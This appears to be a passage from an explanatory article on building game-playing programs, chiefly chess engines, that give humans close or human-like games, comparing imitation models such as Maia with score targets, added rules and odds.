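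A general model of human play may still be good enough for an individual. Hamade and colleagues trained 23 juniors, each to imitate one Lichess player, and paired each junior with an Expector that used only the Maia network nearest to that player's rating. The median score was 53.3%, and 18 of the 23 teams were clearly better than Leela's. The juniors in all these tests were programs, so the results don't establish that people would benefit as much. A person might also learn to anticipate the senior, which a fixed Maia network cannot do.

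### When an even score is enough

A score target has advantages for players who want a close game and don't care whether the opponent seems human. The designer needs no archive of human games, the same method can work for many games, and anyone can check the result by counting wins and losses. Minibal's search for balanced positions is an example of this approach.

Models of human play also need this kind of check, because accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the right strength. Only games against people showed how far Allie without search fell short of strong players.

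The objection to score targets is that people usually want more from a close game than an even total. For example, AlphaDDA1's total against one Othello opponent was fairly even, but its results differed greatly depending on whether it moved first or second. The designer can add a requirement, such as balanced results whether the program moves first or second, or Minibal's rule of playing every forced win it finds.

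Each added rule excludes some unwanted behaviour without requiring human data, and a few rules may be enough for a simple purpose. The list grows quickly when the program is meant to resemble a person, as Koziol found with his hand-written rules for Rodent.

Giving odds makes such rules unnecessary, but a club player who starts with an extra rook gets little practice at punishing the mistakes other club players make.
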